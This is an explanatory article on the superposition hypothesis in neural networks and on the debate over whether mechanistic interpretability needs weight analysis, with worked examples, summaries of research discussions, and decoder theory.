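# The superposition hypothesis and whether interpreting neural networks requires their weights

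## Features, directions and superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, one layer of an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than the layer has numbers, because the properties share those numbers instead of taking one each. The hypothesis matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. They hope to find parts of the network that each have a single meaning, but if many properties share the same parts, the obvious parts will not. Some researchers go further and argue that recordings of a network's activity cannot explain it on their own, so one must also analyse its weights, the numbers fixed by training.

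### Layers, activations and weights

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Large language models use thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example.

A layer's activations are numbers, and researchers usually call them neurons if the layer applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights connect one layer to the next. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the nonlinear function. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

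Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two properties of a text, how French it is and how much it is about dogs. The first neuron carries the French value and the second the dog value. A text with a French value of 2 and a dog value of 1 has the activation (2, 1). A neuron in the next layer with weights (2, 0) receives 2×2 + 0×1 = 4. Its input depends only on the French value, because the dog value is multiplied by 0.

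Each property in this example has a feature direction, (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for dogs. The activation is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by the value of its property. The directions don't have to run along the neurons. If both are turned by 45 degrees, French becomes (0.71, 0.71), dogs becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the same passage has the activation (0.71, 2.12). Multiplying this activation by the French direction entry by entry and adding the results recovers the French value, since 0.71×0.71 + 2.12×0.71 is 2, up to rounding. The same calculation with the dog direction gives 1. This operation is the dot product. It is zero for two perpendicular directions, so the value of one property doesn't affect the reading of the other.

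### What counts as a feature

We assumed that French and dogs were features, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of its features, and researchers disagree about what counts as one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes those a network has learned but people don't yet understand. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

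*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a feature more narrowly. Its activity must predict a concept and also causally affect how the network expresses that concept. The causal requirement matters because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, even networks with random, untrained weights allow a simple linear readout of broad families of functions of the input. A property can therefore be read from a layer even if no later layer uses that property. In the broad sense, a feature is a property that a network represents, while in the narrow sense the network must also use it. The claim that a network has more features than dimensions is easier to defend in the broad sense.

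### The two conditions for superposition

If the two-neuron layer also has to represent a third property, such as how much the text looks like computer code, the three directions can't all be perpendicular, because they lie in a plane. The best one can do is spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart, with French at (1, 0), dogs at (−0.5, 0.87) and code at (−0.5, −0.87). Shi and colleagues work through this arrangement.

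A passage with value 2 for French and 0 for dogs and code has the activation (2, 0). The three dot products are 2 for French and −1 each for dogs and code. The two −1 readings are interference, which is error in one feature's reading caused by other features whose directions overlap with its own. ReLU removes the interference here because it sets negative numbers to zero. But if a passage has value 2 for both French and dogs, interference reduces each reading to 1, half its true value. If all three properties are present in equal strength, the directions cancel to (0, 0). A text with none of the properties has the same activation, so no method of reading the activation could tell the two texts apart.

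So the arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. Researchers call this condition sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many features are active on any one input. Sparsity is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example: language models have learned about several of them, although their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A layer with thousands of dimensions can also hold many directions that are much closer to perpendicular than three can be in a plane.

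Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned this into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if

1. each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. some decoder, meaning a rule that takes the activation and returns feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

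They measure recovery by R², which is 1 minus the decoder's mean squared error divided by the variance of the feature. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0. Because the error is averaged over inputs, a decoder may fail badly on rare combinations, such as the text with all three properties, and still pass.

Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when weighted sums suffice to recover a feature, and non-linear when the decoder needs something like ReLU. A linear decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions when features occur together in the data, as "December" and "Christmas" do, because the overlap then helps recovery instead of interfering with it.

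These conditions don't specify how many features there are. Shi and colleagues point out that a set with no more features than dimensions can meet them, such as two slanted directions in a plane. The superposition hypothesis is the stronger claim that the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built this excess into their own criterion, which is that the matrix of dot products between all the feature directions has no inverse. This is always true when directions outnumber dimensions. But counting directions can't replace the second condition, because a plane can contain a thousand directions even though a thousand values can't be recovered from two numbers.

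### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis was proposed to explain such neurons. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

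Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, as the rotated example shows. After the 45-degree rotation, the first neuron's activation rises with French and falls with dogs, while the second's rises with both, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two features still have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, so each value can be recovered exactly, without interference. Polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, while the dot products between feature directions stay the same under rotation. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron can even take part in representing every input without any superposition.

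Whether training favors features that line up with individual neurons depends on the layer. Where nothing distinguishes the individual neurons, one can rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the network computes. In the example, the next neuron's weights would change from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41), and it would still receive 4. A function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, removes this freedom and encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such a layer's axes a privileged basis, and they add that it does not guarantee alignment.

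### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that features have directions in the first place. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Prieto and colleagues, a layer satisfies it for a given list of properties if its activation h on an input x is approximately

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … ,

where ρ₁(x) is the strength of the first property in the input and w₁ is its fixed direction. The properties themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from their strengths to the activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues think that networks favour this format because each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

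Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented this way, from a weak one, on which some are. They cite substantial evidence against the strong version. In one often-discussed case, some language models arrange days and months around a circle rather than along a line. However, Shi and colleagues caution that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated features, each with its own direction.

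Superposition requires only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and only for the features in question. Without directions, nothing could overlap, and the first condition would be meaningless. But the linear representation hypothesis does not imply superposition. A layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent 300 features linearly along 300 perpendicular directions, with no overlap. An experiment that finds a direction for a concept, or even changes a network's behaviour by pushing activations along it, therefore supports linearity but does not show whether the network uses superposition.

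### History of the idea

Elhage and colleagues trace the idea back to *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). In that paper, Arora, Li and colleagues studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The word "tie" gets a single vector although it can mean a garment, a drawn match or a physical act. Under a simplified statistical model of text, they proved that this vector is approximately an average of the vectors the separate senses would have had, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To separate the senses, they used sparse coding, which writes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a shared list, in this case of about 2,000 entries.

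Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, applied the argument to the internal vectors of two larger networks, one that reconstructs faces and one that writes captions for images. Goh reasoned that a vector can hold far more components than it has entries if only a few are present at a time, and recovered recognisable ones, such as a direction of lighting or "people with umbrellas". He also asked whether the network actually represents the data by sparse coding or whether sparse coding is only an approximation, which is still an open question.

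In 2020 Olah and colleagues found the phenomenon another way, by following the weights of InceptionV1. One of its neurons detects cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The weights then spread the car signal over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, and no neuron in that layer is as specific to cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm, provided that cars and dogs seldom appear together. Two years later Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data, where they knew the features in advance.

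### Recordings, interventions and weights

To apply an activation-based method, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts or images and stores one layer's activations in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The method then needs only this table. Elhage and colleagues describe finding features as finding two new tables whose product approximates the recorded one. The first table, which is mostly zeros, gives the amount of each feature in each input, and the second lists the feature directions. Sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks, do this on a large scale. Linear probes use the same recordings plus human labels for one chosen property. A transcoder is trained on recordings of a layer's inputs and outputs, so it learns to imitate the layer's computation without using its weights.

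Weight-based methods start from the weight matrices. Take again the neuron with weights (1.41, 1.41) that follows the rotated layer. Its raw weights make it appear to draw equally on two polysemantic neurons. Along the feature directions, its connection to French is 1.41×0.71 + 1.41×0.71 = 2, and its connection to dogs is −1 + 1 = 0. These numbers, called virtual weights, show that the neuron draws on French and not on dogs. Calculating them requires the feature directions, which usually come from activations. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that reverse engineering a network requires understanding its weights, but that the weights make sense only to someone who understands the neurons. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights directly into components that add up to the original weights, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. According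 to Shi and colleagues, its demonstrations remain smaller than those of dictionaries learned from activations.

The claim that interpretation "requires the weights" can mean three things. The weakest is that somebody must have the weights, which is trivially true because without them there would be no network to run or record. A stronger claim is that the investigator must be able to interfere with the running network, either by overwriting an activation and watching the output or by computing gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes inside the network. Both methods use the weights without requiring anyone to examine them. A gradient does reveal something about the weights, but only about their combined effect near one particular input. The strongest claim is that the investigator must analyze the weights themselves. Showing that recordings are not enough does not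 establish this claim, because interventions might supply what the recordings lack.

### How recent surveys rate the hypothesis

Neither survey treats superposition as settled for large networks. Shi and colleagues (September 2026) accept that small experimental networks demonstrate the trade-off between capacity and interference. But they report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotated directions or redundancy due to noise in training.

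Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". They cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were no more features than neurons, and note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. In favour of the hypothesis, they cite the millions of features that these methods have extracted from language models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons and some shown to influence behaviour. This is good evidence that directions are better units of analysis than neurons. It is harder to establish whether a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because investigators choose how many entries a dictionary has before training it.

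## The argument that superposition makes weights necessary

Superposition is a claim about activations, so it takes a further argument to get from there to the weights. Different researchers have defended different parts of that argument. In full it has four premises:

1. Neither the neurons of a layer nor any rotation of them are the right units for explaining the network.
2. Recordings of one layer's activations do not settle which features the network uses.
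3. Running the network with interventions or gradients does not settle it either.
4. The weights hold the missing information in a form that researchers can extract.

If all four are true, anyone who wants to explain the network has to analyse its weights. "Feature" here has the narrow sense of a property that the network uses.

The argument concludes that weights are necessary, meaning that recordings, interventions and gradients could never yield an explanation, or could do so only with more resources than anyone has. This is stronger than the claim that weights are relevant, which requires only that knowing them makes an explanation easier to find or check.

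### Neurons, rotations and a network that draws animals

A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 axes, and so does any rotation of it. If the network uses 1,001 features with different directions, at least one of them lies off the axes in every rotation. Superposition therefore implies the first premise, provided the network uses the features. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions but uses fewer, some rotation might still provide the right units.

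Commenters debated that proviso under an online discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Neel Nanda imagined a sparse autoencoder with sixteen times as many latents (entries in its dictionary) as the layer has dimensions. If people can interpret half of the latents, the layer has eight times as many interpretable directions as dimensions, which Nanda considered clear evidence of superposition. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who thought superposition "basically not real", answered with a thought experiment.

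A network that draws animals on request might use its first thirty layers to reduce the request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers to turn those numbers into shapes. Nothing in the second half would depend on "giraffe" as such, because a giraffe is only one setting of the fifty numbers. But Bushnaq guesses that a sparse autoencoder trained on the second half, using requests for many animals, would have latents that stand for giraffes, elephants and so on. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". The latents could far outnumber the dimensions, and people could interpret every one, even though the network computed with only fifty variables, which fit easily along fifty perpendicular directions.

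Bushnaq objects more generally that sparsity selects the wrong kind of variable. Temperature and volume are good variables for describing a gas because they can take any combination of values and both always have a value. A method that rewards having few active latents is biased against variables like these.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, found this convincing for the drawing network but not for language models. The drawing network does the same task on every input, while a language model can do a huge number of tasks and does roughly one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with fifty variables each. Giving every variable its own direction would take 50,000 dimensions, and a layer may have only a few thousand. It would also be wasteful, because most combinations of variables would be nonsense, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb. So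 nostalgebraist expects the network to reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. A single task's variables may all be active together, but they are still sparse across all inputs because the task is rare.

The number of tasks also limits how wrong a dictionary can be. A dictionary with 100,000 latents has about 100 for each of 1,000 tasks, which is enough to represent fifty attributes of animals but not 1,000 species. Using one latent per species would be sparser, but the shortage of latents pushes the dictionary towards attributes.

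This reply makes it plausible that language models use more features than they have dimensions, but it relies on a guess about how many variables the tasks share. If a network uses one size variable for animals, houses and economies, the total is smaller. Nanda's count does not settle the question either, because the species latents in the drawing network would pass it.

### Ten colours and ten shapes

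A smaller example shows how much depends on what one counts. Each input is a picture of one object in one of ten colours and one of ten shapes. A layer with 30 neurons gives each colour and each shape its own direction of length 1, and all 20 directions are perpendicular to one another. The activation for a red square is the red direction plus the square direction.

One can read this layer as representing 20 features, two of which are active on any input. Twenty perpendicular directions fit into 30 dimensions, so on this reading there is no superposition.

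One can also read it as representing 100 features, "red square", "red circle" and so on, with exactly one active. Each feature's direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. These directions overlap. For example, the dot product of "red square" with "red circle" is 1 because they share a colour. When the input is a red square, the 100 dot products are 2 for "red square", 1 for the 18 combinations that share either its colour or its shape, and 0 for the other 81. If a decoder subtracts 1 from each dot product and applies ReLU, only "red square" remains, with the value 1. So the decoder recovers all 100 features perfectly from 30 numbers. Superposition requires only that the features overlap, can be recovered and outnumber the dimensions, and these features meet all three conditions.

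The activations are the same in both readings, but later layers use them differently. A neuron that responds to red objects of any shape needs only the red direction. It has one connection if we count 20 features and ten if we count 100. A neuron that responds only to red octagons, perhaps because they are stop signs, adds the red and octagon values and subtracts 1, so its input is 1 for a red octagon and at most 0 for anything else. It has one connection if we count 100 features and two if we count 20.

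Suppose one network's next layer has only neurons of the "any red object" kind, and another's has a neuron for each of the 100 combinations. The two networks' activations in the 30-neuron layer can be identical on every input, even though the first network uses 20 features and the second uses 100. No analysis of that layer's recordings can then determine which network they came from. This proves the second premise without assuming superposition, since one of the two networks has none.

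Even if the arrangement of a trained network's activations doesn't prove how the network uses them, it might be good evidence, because training shapes a layer together with the layers that follow it. How useful this evidence is in practice depends on how often it is misleading.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that activation space interpretability often misleads. They distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of the recordings, from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. To make "features of the model" precise, they suggest drawing the network's computation as a graph of features and choosing the features that give the graph the fewest connections. They claim that methods that analyze one layer at a time are likely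 to find features of the activations, and they describe four ways this can happen.

Activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, which always fall on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve, even though the network doesn't use it. Text is full of such patterns, and a network of limited size cannot use them all.

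Sam Marks had tested a version of this worry in the 2023 discussion. Marks and two collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and then on a copy with randomised weights. If the latents merely reflected patterns in the text, the copy should have yielded good ones too, but it did not. Its most interesting latents responded to a single token such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than a tenth of all tokens with no visible pattern. When the experimenters left the embedding layer intact, so that each token kept its learned vector, the best latents responded to small groups of tokens such as "make", "makes" and "making". Adam Jermyn reported a similar result from a separate experiment, although ryan_greenblatt pointed out that automated scores had shown a less clear difference between the trained and random networks.

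So sparse autoencoders do pick up something that training produced. But Marks called the test partial, and it couldn't show that the drawing network uses species. Randomising that network's weights would destroy the fifty attributes, and the species latents would probably disappear with them even if the trained network never used species. Marks was also optimistic on theoretical grounds, because a model that learns to predict text gains from almost any correlation in it, so most clusters in its activations should be concepts it has learned.

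A dictionary can also divide the right region in the wrong places. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine activations that lie along a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with 500 latents might divide the curve into 500 short segments, while the network uses 100 directions, spaced widely along most of the curve and closely where precision matters. Finding where precision matters requires looking at the later computation. They report that a sparse autoencoder trained on the input to the first layer of GPT-2 small does find a set of latents like this for the positions of words in a text.

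The next case is a two-by-two version of the colours and shapes example. Even if later layers read colour and shape separately, a sparse autoencoder with four latents will learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because then only one latent is active at a time. The usual training penalty, the sum of the latents' values, has the same effect in the larger example. For directions of length 1, the sum is 1.41 for a combined latent but 2 for separate colour and shape latents.

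Chughtai and Bushnaq add that the combined set gives a shorter description, but this depends on the method of counting. Choosing one of 100 combinations takes about 6.6 bits, and so does choosing one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, while the separate dictionary needs only 20 directions instead of 100. Sparse autoencoders don't always favour combinations either. If three colours and three shapes are active at once in every pairing, the combined dictionary needs nine active latents and the separate one only six. One of the two made this point in the comments and added that it doesn't help, because a network need not use whichever set is sparser.

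The fourth case concerns the by-products of a calculation. Take ten ReLU neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². The next layer needs only that sum, which corresponds to a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The recorded activations don't distinguish this direction from others, so a decomposition will probably return several others. This problem can arise without superposition, but superposition makes it worse. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and each function leaves its own by-products. Many of these might look interpretable, since they would be active on the right sort of input.

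### Objections to the case against activations

Several readers of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* accepted its examples but not the claim in its title. One argued that finding "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square" is a minor fault, because we still learn which concepts the network represents, only at a different level of detail. The same reader added that the combined influence of all the red latents on later layers should equal the influence of "red".

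The authors replied that this defence works equally well for raw neurons. Neurons describe the activations with no error, and every feature direction is some combination of them, so neurons too have the right content at the wrong level of detail. The whole task is to work out the right combinations from the later computation. The reader answered that knowing the concepts without the exact structure is still very different from knowing neither. The two sides disagree largely about goals. A safety monitor that watches for a concept may need only the concept, while a full account of how the network computes its answer needs the structure.

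Another reader observed that the activations alone could reveal that colour and shape separate. In the ten-by-ten example, the 100 combined directions span only 19 dimensions, which is a strong hint that they have parts. The authors agreed, but asked how one would know that the network uses this separation. The reader also suggested that one-layer decompositions might be a good first step that later layers could correct, and asked whether the post contained a conclusive argument against this. The authors said it did not, which is why the title includes "may be".

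The post's conclusion is also narrower than "analyse the weights". It criticises methods that explain each layer's activations in isolation, and lists three remedies: guessing in advance what form the computation takes, using activations or gradients from several layers, or using the weights. The post therefore supports the second premise, but it leaves the third open because only the last remedy is weight-based.

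### What interventions and gradients can settle

Taken literally, the third premise is false, because an investigator who can overwrite activations without limit can measure the weights. In the earlier example, a neuron with weights (1.41, 1.41) followed the rotated French-and-dogs layer. Setting that layer's activation to (0, 0) gives a baseline for the neuron's total input. Changing it to (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the total input by 1.41, which is the corresponding weight. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs, this method takes 10,001 runs. Computing a gradient is quicker, because the gradient of a neuron's total input with respect to the previous layer's activations is the list of the neuron's weights.

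Weight analysis still has a purpose, because someone who measures all the weights this way still has to make sense of them. But the third premise is now defensible only as the claim that a feasible number of interventions, chosen without studying the weights, will not identify the features that the network uses.

In several of the standard examples, gradients or changes to the activations can provide information that recordings of activations do not. A reader of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* tried the x² network and found, as the paper had predicted, that the recordings did not reveal the important direction. Gradients did, because the output is a weighted sum of the ten neurons and its gradient is the list of those ten weights. For the animal-drawing network, Bushnaq's own account contains a test. If the fifty variables are set to values that fit a unicorn, the network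 will draw one, even if it has never seen a unicorn and its first thirty layers could not have produced those values. A network that stored a separate drawing routine for each species would not be expected to succeed. In the example with colours and shapes, one can replace red with blue in the activation and check whether the effect on later neurons is the same for every shape.

Adrià Garriga-alonso described a harder case in the 2023 discussion. A network lies if any one of several features is active, but in the training data one of these features almost never appears without another. A probe for lying can then ignore that feature without losing accuracy, though the weights show that the feature affects whether the network lies. Garriga-alonso added that one could also catch the probe's error by searching for activations that fool it. The weights are therefore relevant here and would probably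 save effort, but they are not needed.

Marks considered two features that coincide in every dataset researchers can label: "this statement is true" and "people believe this statement". A probe trained on such data might track either one. Marks proposed telling them apart by their causes, since a feature for what people believe should depend on features for social reasoning. Tracing causes requires information about connections. The weights contain this information, but Marks suggested getting it by overwriting activations.

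Interventions have weaknesses, and superposition adds to them. With French, dogs and code at 120 degrees to each other, the three directions sum to zero, so the three readings, which are dot products with those directions, always sum to zero too. Raising the French reading therefore changes at least one of the others. If a text's dog reading is 2, adding 1 along the French direction lowers it to 1.5. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the side effects on any one feature are much smaller, but an intervention can disturb many more features. To that extent, superposition supports the third premise.

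Successful steering is also hard to interpret. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post thought that steering a network along a direction was enough to show that the network uses it. One reply was that a direction close to the true one would produce nearly the same effect, and that nobody knows exactly what the network should do after being steered. Interventions are more useful for testing a proposed feature than for finding one.

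The interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* proposes to search for the directions to which a model's output is most sensitive and compare them with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The aim is to find evidence for features that does not depend on the choice of dataset. Another possible method is to learn a dictionary from gradients. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one participant was excited about this idea but knew of no attempt on larger models, and another had found a related method painful to train and very sensitive to its settings.

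Using more than one layer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Transcoders capture some of the computation because they imitate a whole layer. But suppose the layer only rotates the plane that contains the unused curve. A transcoder could divide the curve into segments and predict the rotated segments from the originals, even though the network does nothing specific to the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept this example and doubt that any public method, in its basic form, handles all of their cases. They were judging the methods of early 2025, so a later method of this kind might still work.

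### Whether the weights give up the information

The weights and the input together determine every activation and output, so in one sense the weights must contain whatever information the recordings lack. For the fourth premise to hold, researchers must also be able to extract that information.

Superposition makes the weights harder to read. Each weight connects two neurons, so if neurons are the wrong units, individual weights are too. Virtual weights connect features instead, but they depend on the feature directions, and getting those from recordings brings back all the problems above. Where the directions overlap, some virtual weights, called interference weights, exist only because of the overlap.

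ryan_greenblatt was sceptical about connections for a similar reason. In the 2023 discussion he imagined searching a model for its notion of truth and finding perhaps 30,000 features that look somewhat like truth, with many faint connections that only add to the confusion.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components without first finding feature directions. They argue, in part, that nothing in the training of a sparse dictionary encourages simple connections between the latents of one layer and those of the next. A larger dictionary has more latents and so more connections, even if the layer does something very simple.

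They illustrate this with a layer that applies a single linear map to activations from a language model. A transcoder can describe the layer with more and more latents, each active on a narrower set of inputs, and its training will reward this. Components of the weights have to add up to the original weights, so more cannot be added freely. The best description of this layer is a single component that performs the entire map. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular component, which would tie features to what the network uses.

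This is a good reason to think that weights constrain an explanation in a way that recordings do not, but it doesn't yet show that the constraint is strong enough in practice. Braun and colleagues considered their 2025 method suitable only for toy models, because it took a lot of computation and often needed extensive tuning to find the correct answer. In the worst case, its memory use would grow with the square of the number of weights, so a model with a billion weights would require storing a billion billion numbers. They expected more efficient versions to be possible.

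The method also depends on activations, since it runs the network on data and uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input. Some reliance on data may be unavoidable. A reader of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out that someone who knows everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B still can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The claim that interpreting a network requires its weights would be wrong if it meant that the weights alone are enough.

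### Each without the other

Recordings can be insufficient even without superposition. Suppose French and dogs have perpendicular directions in a two-neuron layer, and their values vary independently, both following the same bell curve around zero. The recorded activations then form a round cloud. Any two perpendicular directions describe it equally well, so more recordings won't identify the right pair. Only the next layer shows which directions the network uses. The unused curve and the x² network are other examples. In all these cases, the missing information is about what the network uses, and interventions or gradients could supply it.

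*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts, describes a problem that adding dictionary entries would not solve. In this version of the animal example, the network uses both species and attributes, and its 1,000 species directions lie in a space spanned by fifty attribute directions. Some circuits (parts of the network that do a specific job) use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Others use the furriness direction to determine whether someone with an allergy is in trouble, or the size direction in connection with houses or economic growth.

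In a sparse dictionary, the activation is supposed to equal the sum of all the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Here the species alone add up to the activation, and so do the attributes alone, so a dictionary with both adds up to twice the activation. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but then a circuit that reads the elephant direction gets half its input from "elephant" and the other half from the fifty attributes. Every circuit then looks complicated, whereas half of them would look simple if the dictionary had only species or only attributes.

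A reader objected that an elephant in this network is just a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the real units, and that a true elephant feature would need its own direction, separate from grey or large. Bushnaq answered that one may call the attributes basic, but the circuits that store facts about elephants still use the elephant direction, and anyone who describes those circuits in terms of attributes will struggle even to recognise them. The proposed remedy is to find the circuits first, by splitting either the weights or the transitions between layers, and then see which directions they read and write. The argument depends on whether the circuits of a layer share one set of features, and Bushnaq gives no measurement of how often they don't. It also leaves room for methods that don't use the weights, since one can study a transition between layers through its inputs and outputs.

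Superposition can also hold where nobody needs to analyse weights. In the earlier example, the directions for French, dogs and code are 120 degrees apart. If no text has more than one of these properties, the recorded activations fall on three rays from the origin, one for each feature. A plot of the activations shows all three directions, even though the layer has only two dimensions. One can then find which later neurons depend on French by moving the activation along the French ray and watching which neurons change. Activations in large layers can't be plotted this way, but mathematical results show that directions can also be recovered from recordings in many dimensions, under certain conditions on the data.

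The colours and shapes fail this test because every object has both, so the recordings never contain red on its own. The recordings consist of 100 separate points, and they don't rule out a network that uses 100 features. If some pictures showed a patch of colour with no shape, or an outline with no colour, the 20 directions would appear by themselves in the recordings, but we would still need to examine the later layers to find out whether the network also uses the combinations.

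## Theory: storing more features than dimensions and finding them again

Recovering features from activations requires working out the feature values for each input. A researcher who has only recorded activations must first find the feature directions, and might need the weights to do so. Even the easier task of working out the values when the directions are known depends heavily on the decoder, as an example with two features and one dimension shows.

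### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer produces a single number h. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The layer represents them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues compare several decoders for this layer. One of them estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). For p = 0.05 it gives these results:

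| Active features | Probability | h | Estimates of f₁, f₂ | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| f₁ only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| f₂ only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both estimates are then off by 1, so the expected total error is 2p², or 0.005. If the layer instead stored only f₁ and the decoder always estimated f₂ as 0, the expected error would be p, or 0.05, which is ten times as much. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

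Each feature has variance p(1 − p) = 0.0475 and an expected error of p² = 0.0025, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95. R² approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ has the form a + bh. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ with h is v, because f₂ is independent of f₁, and the variance of h is 2v. The best slope b is therefore v/(2v) = 1/2, and R² is v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2 for any p. At p = 0.05 the estimate is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only f₁ is active and −0.45 when only f₂ is. The total error for the two features is v, or 0.0475. Storing only f₁ and always guessing the average for f₂ would give the same total error, so a linear decoder gains nothing from superposition here.

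The same holds for more features. If m uncorrelated features of equal variance share n dimensions, every linear decoder leaves at least a fraction (m − n)/m of their total variance unexplained. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average R² is therefore at most 0.1. But a linear probe's low R² is weak evidence that a layer lacks a feature, because the information may still be there. In the two-feature example, comparing the linear estimate with a threshold of 0.3 correctly shows whether f₁ is active, except on the rare inputs where both features are active.

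### Three features in a plane

The three directions for French, dogs and code, which are 120 degrees apart, illustrate what a better decoder can and cannot do. Their feature values, f₁, f₂ and f₃, are nonnegative. The dot product of the activation with the first direction is f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2, and the other two dot products follow the same pattern.

As we saw, ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly. If two are active with strengths a and b, their readings fall to a − b/2 and b − a/2, and the weaker feature reads as zero if it is at most half as strong as the other.

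The activation still contains both values, and another decoder can recover them. It subtracts the smallest of the three readings from each reading and multiplies the results by 2/3. For strengths of 2, 2 and 0, the readings are 1, 1 and −2. Subtracting −2 gives 3, 3 and 0, and multiplying by 2/3 gives the true values. The decoder relies on at least one feature being absent, so it works for any two active features.

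Every decoder fails when all three features are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The ReLU readings are then 0.3, 0 and 0, and the better decoder returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The better decoder's values are wrong, but they produce exactly the same activation as the true strengths, because the three directions sum to zero and adding the same amount to all three features therefore changes nothing.

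A general criterion for such collisions uses the spark of a set of directions, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, includes the theorem that if an explanation has fewer active features than half the spark, every other explanation has more. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, so the theorem covers one active feature but not two. The limit has to be this strict because the theorem allows negative values. French and dogs, each at strength 1, produce the same activation as code at strength −1. The decoder above could handle two active features only because we ruled out negative values.

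### How small the overlaps can be

The Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular the directions in a larger layer can be. Among m directions of length 1 in n dimensions, where m is larger than n, at least one pair has a dot product whose absolute value is at least

√((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

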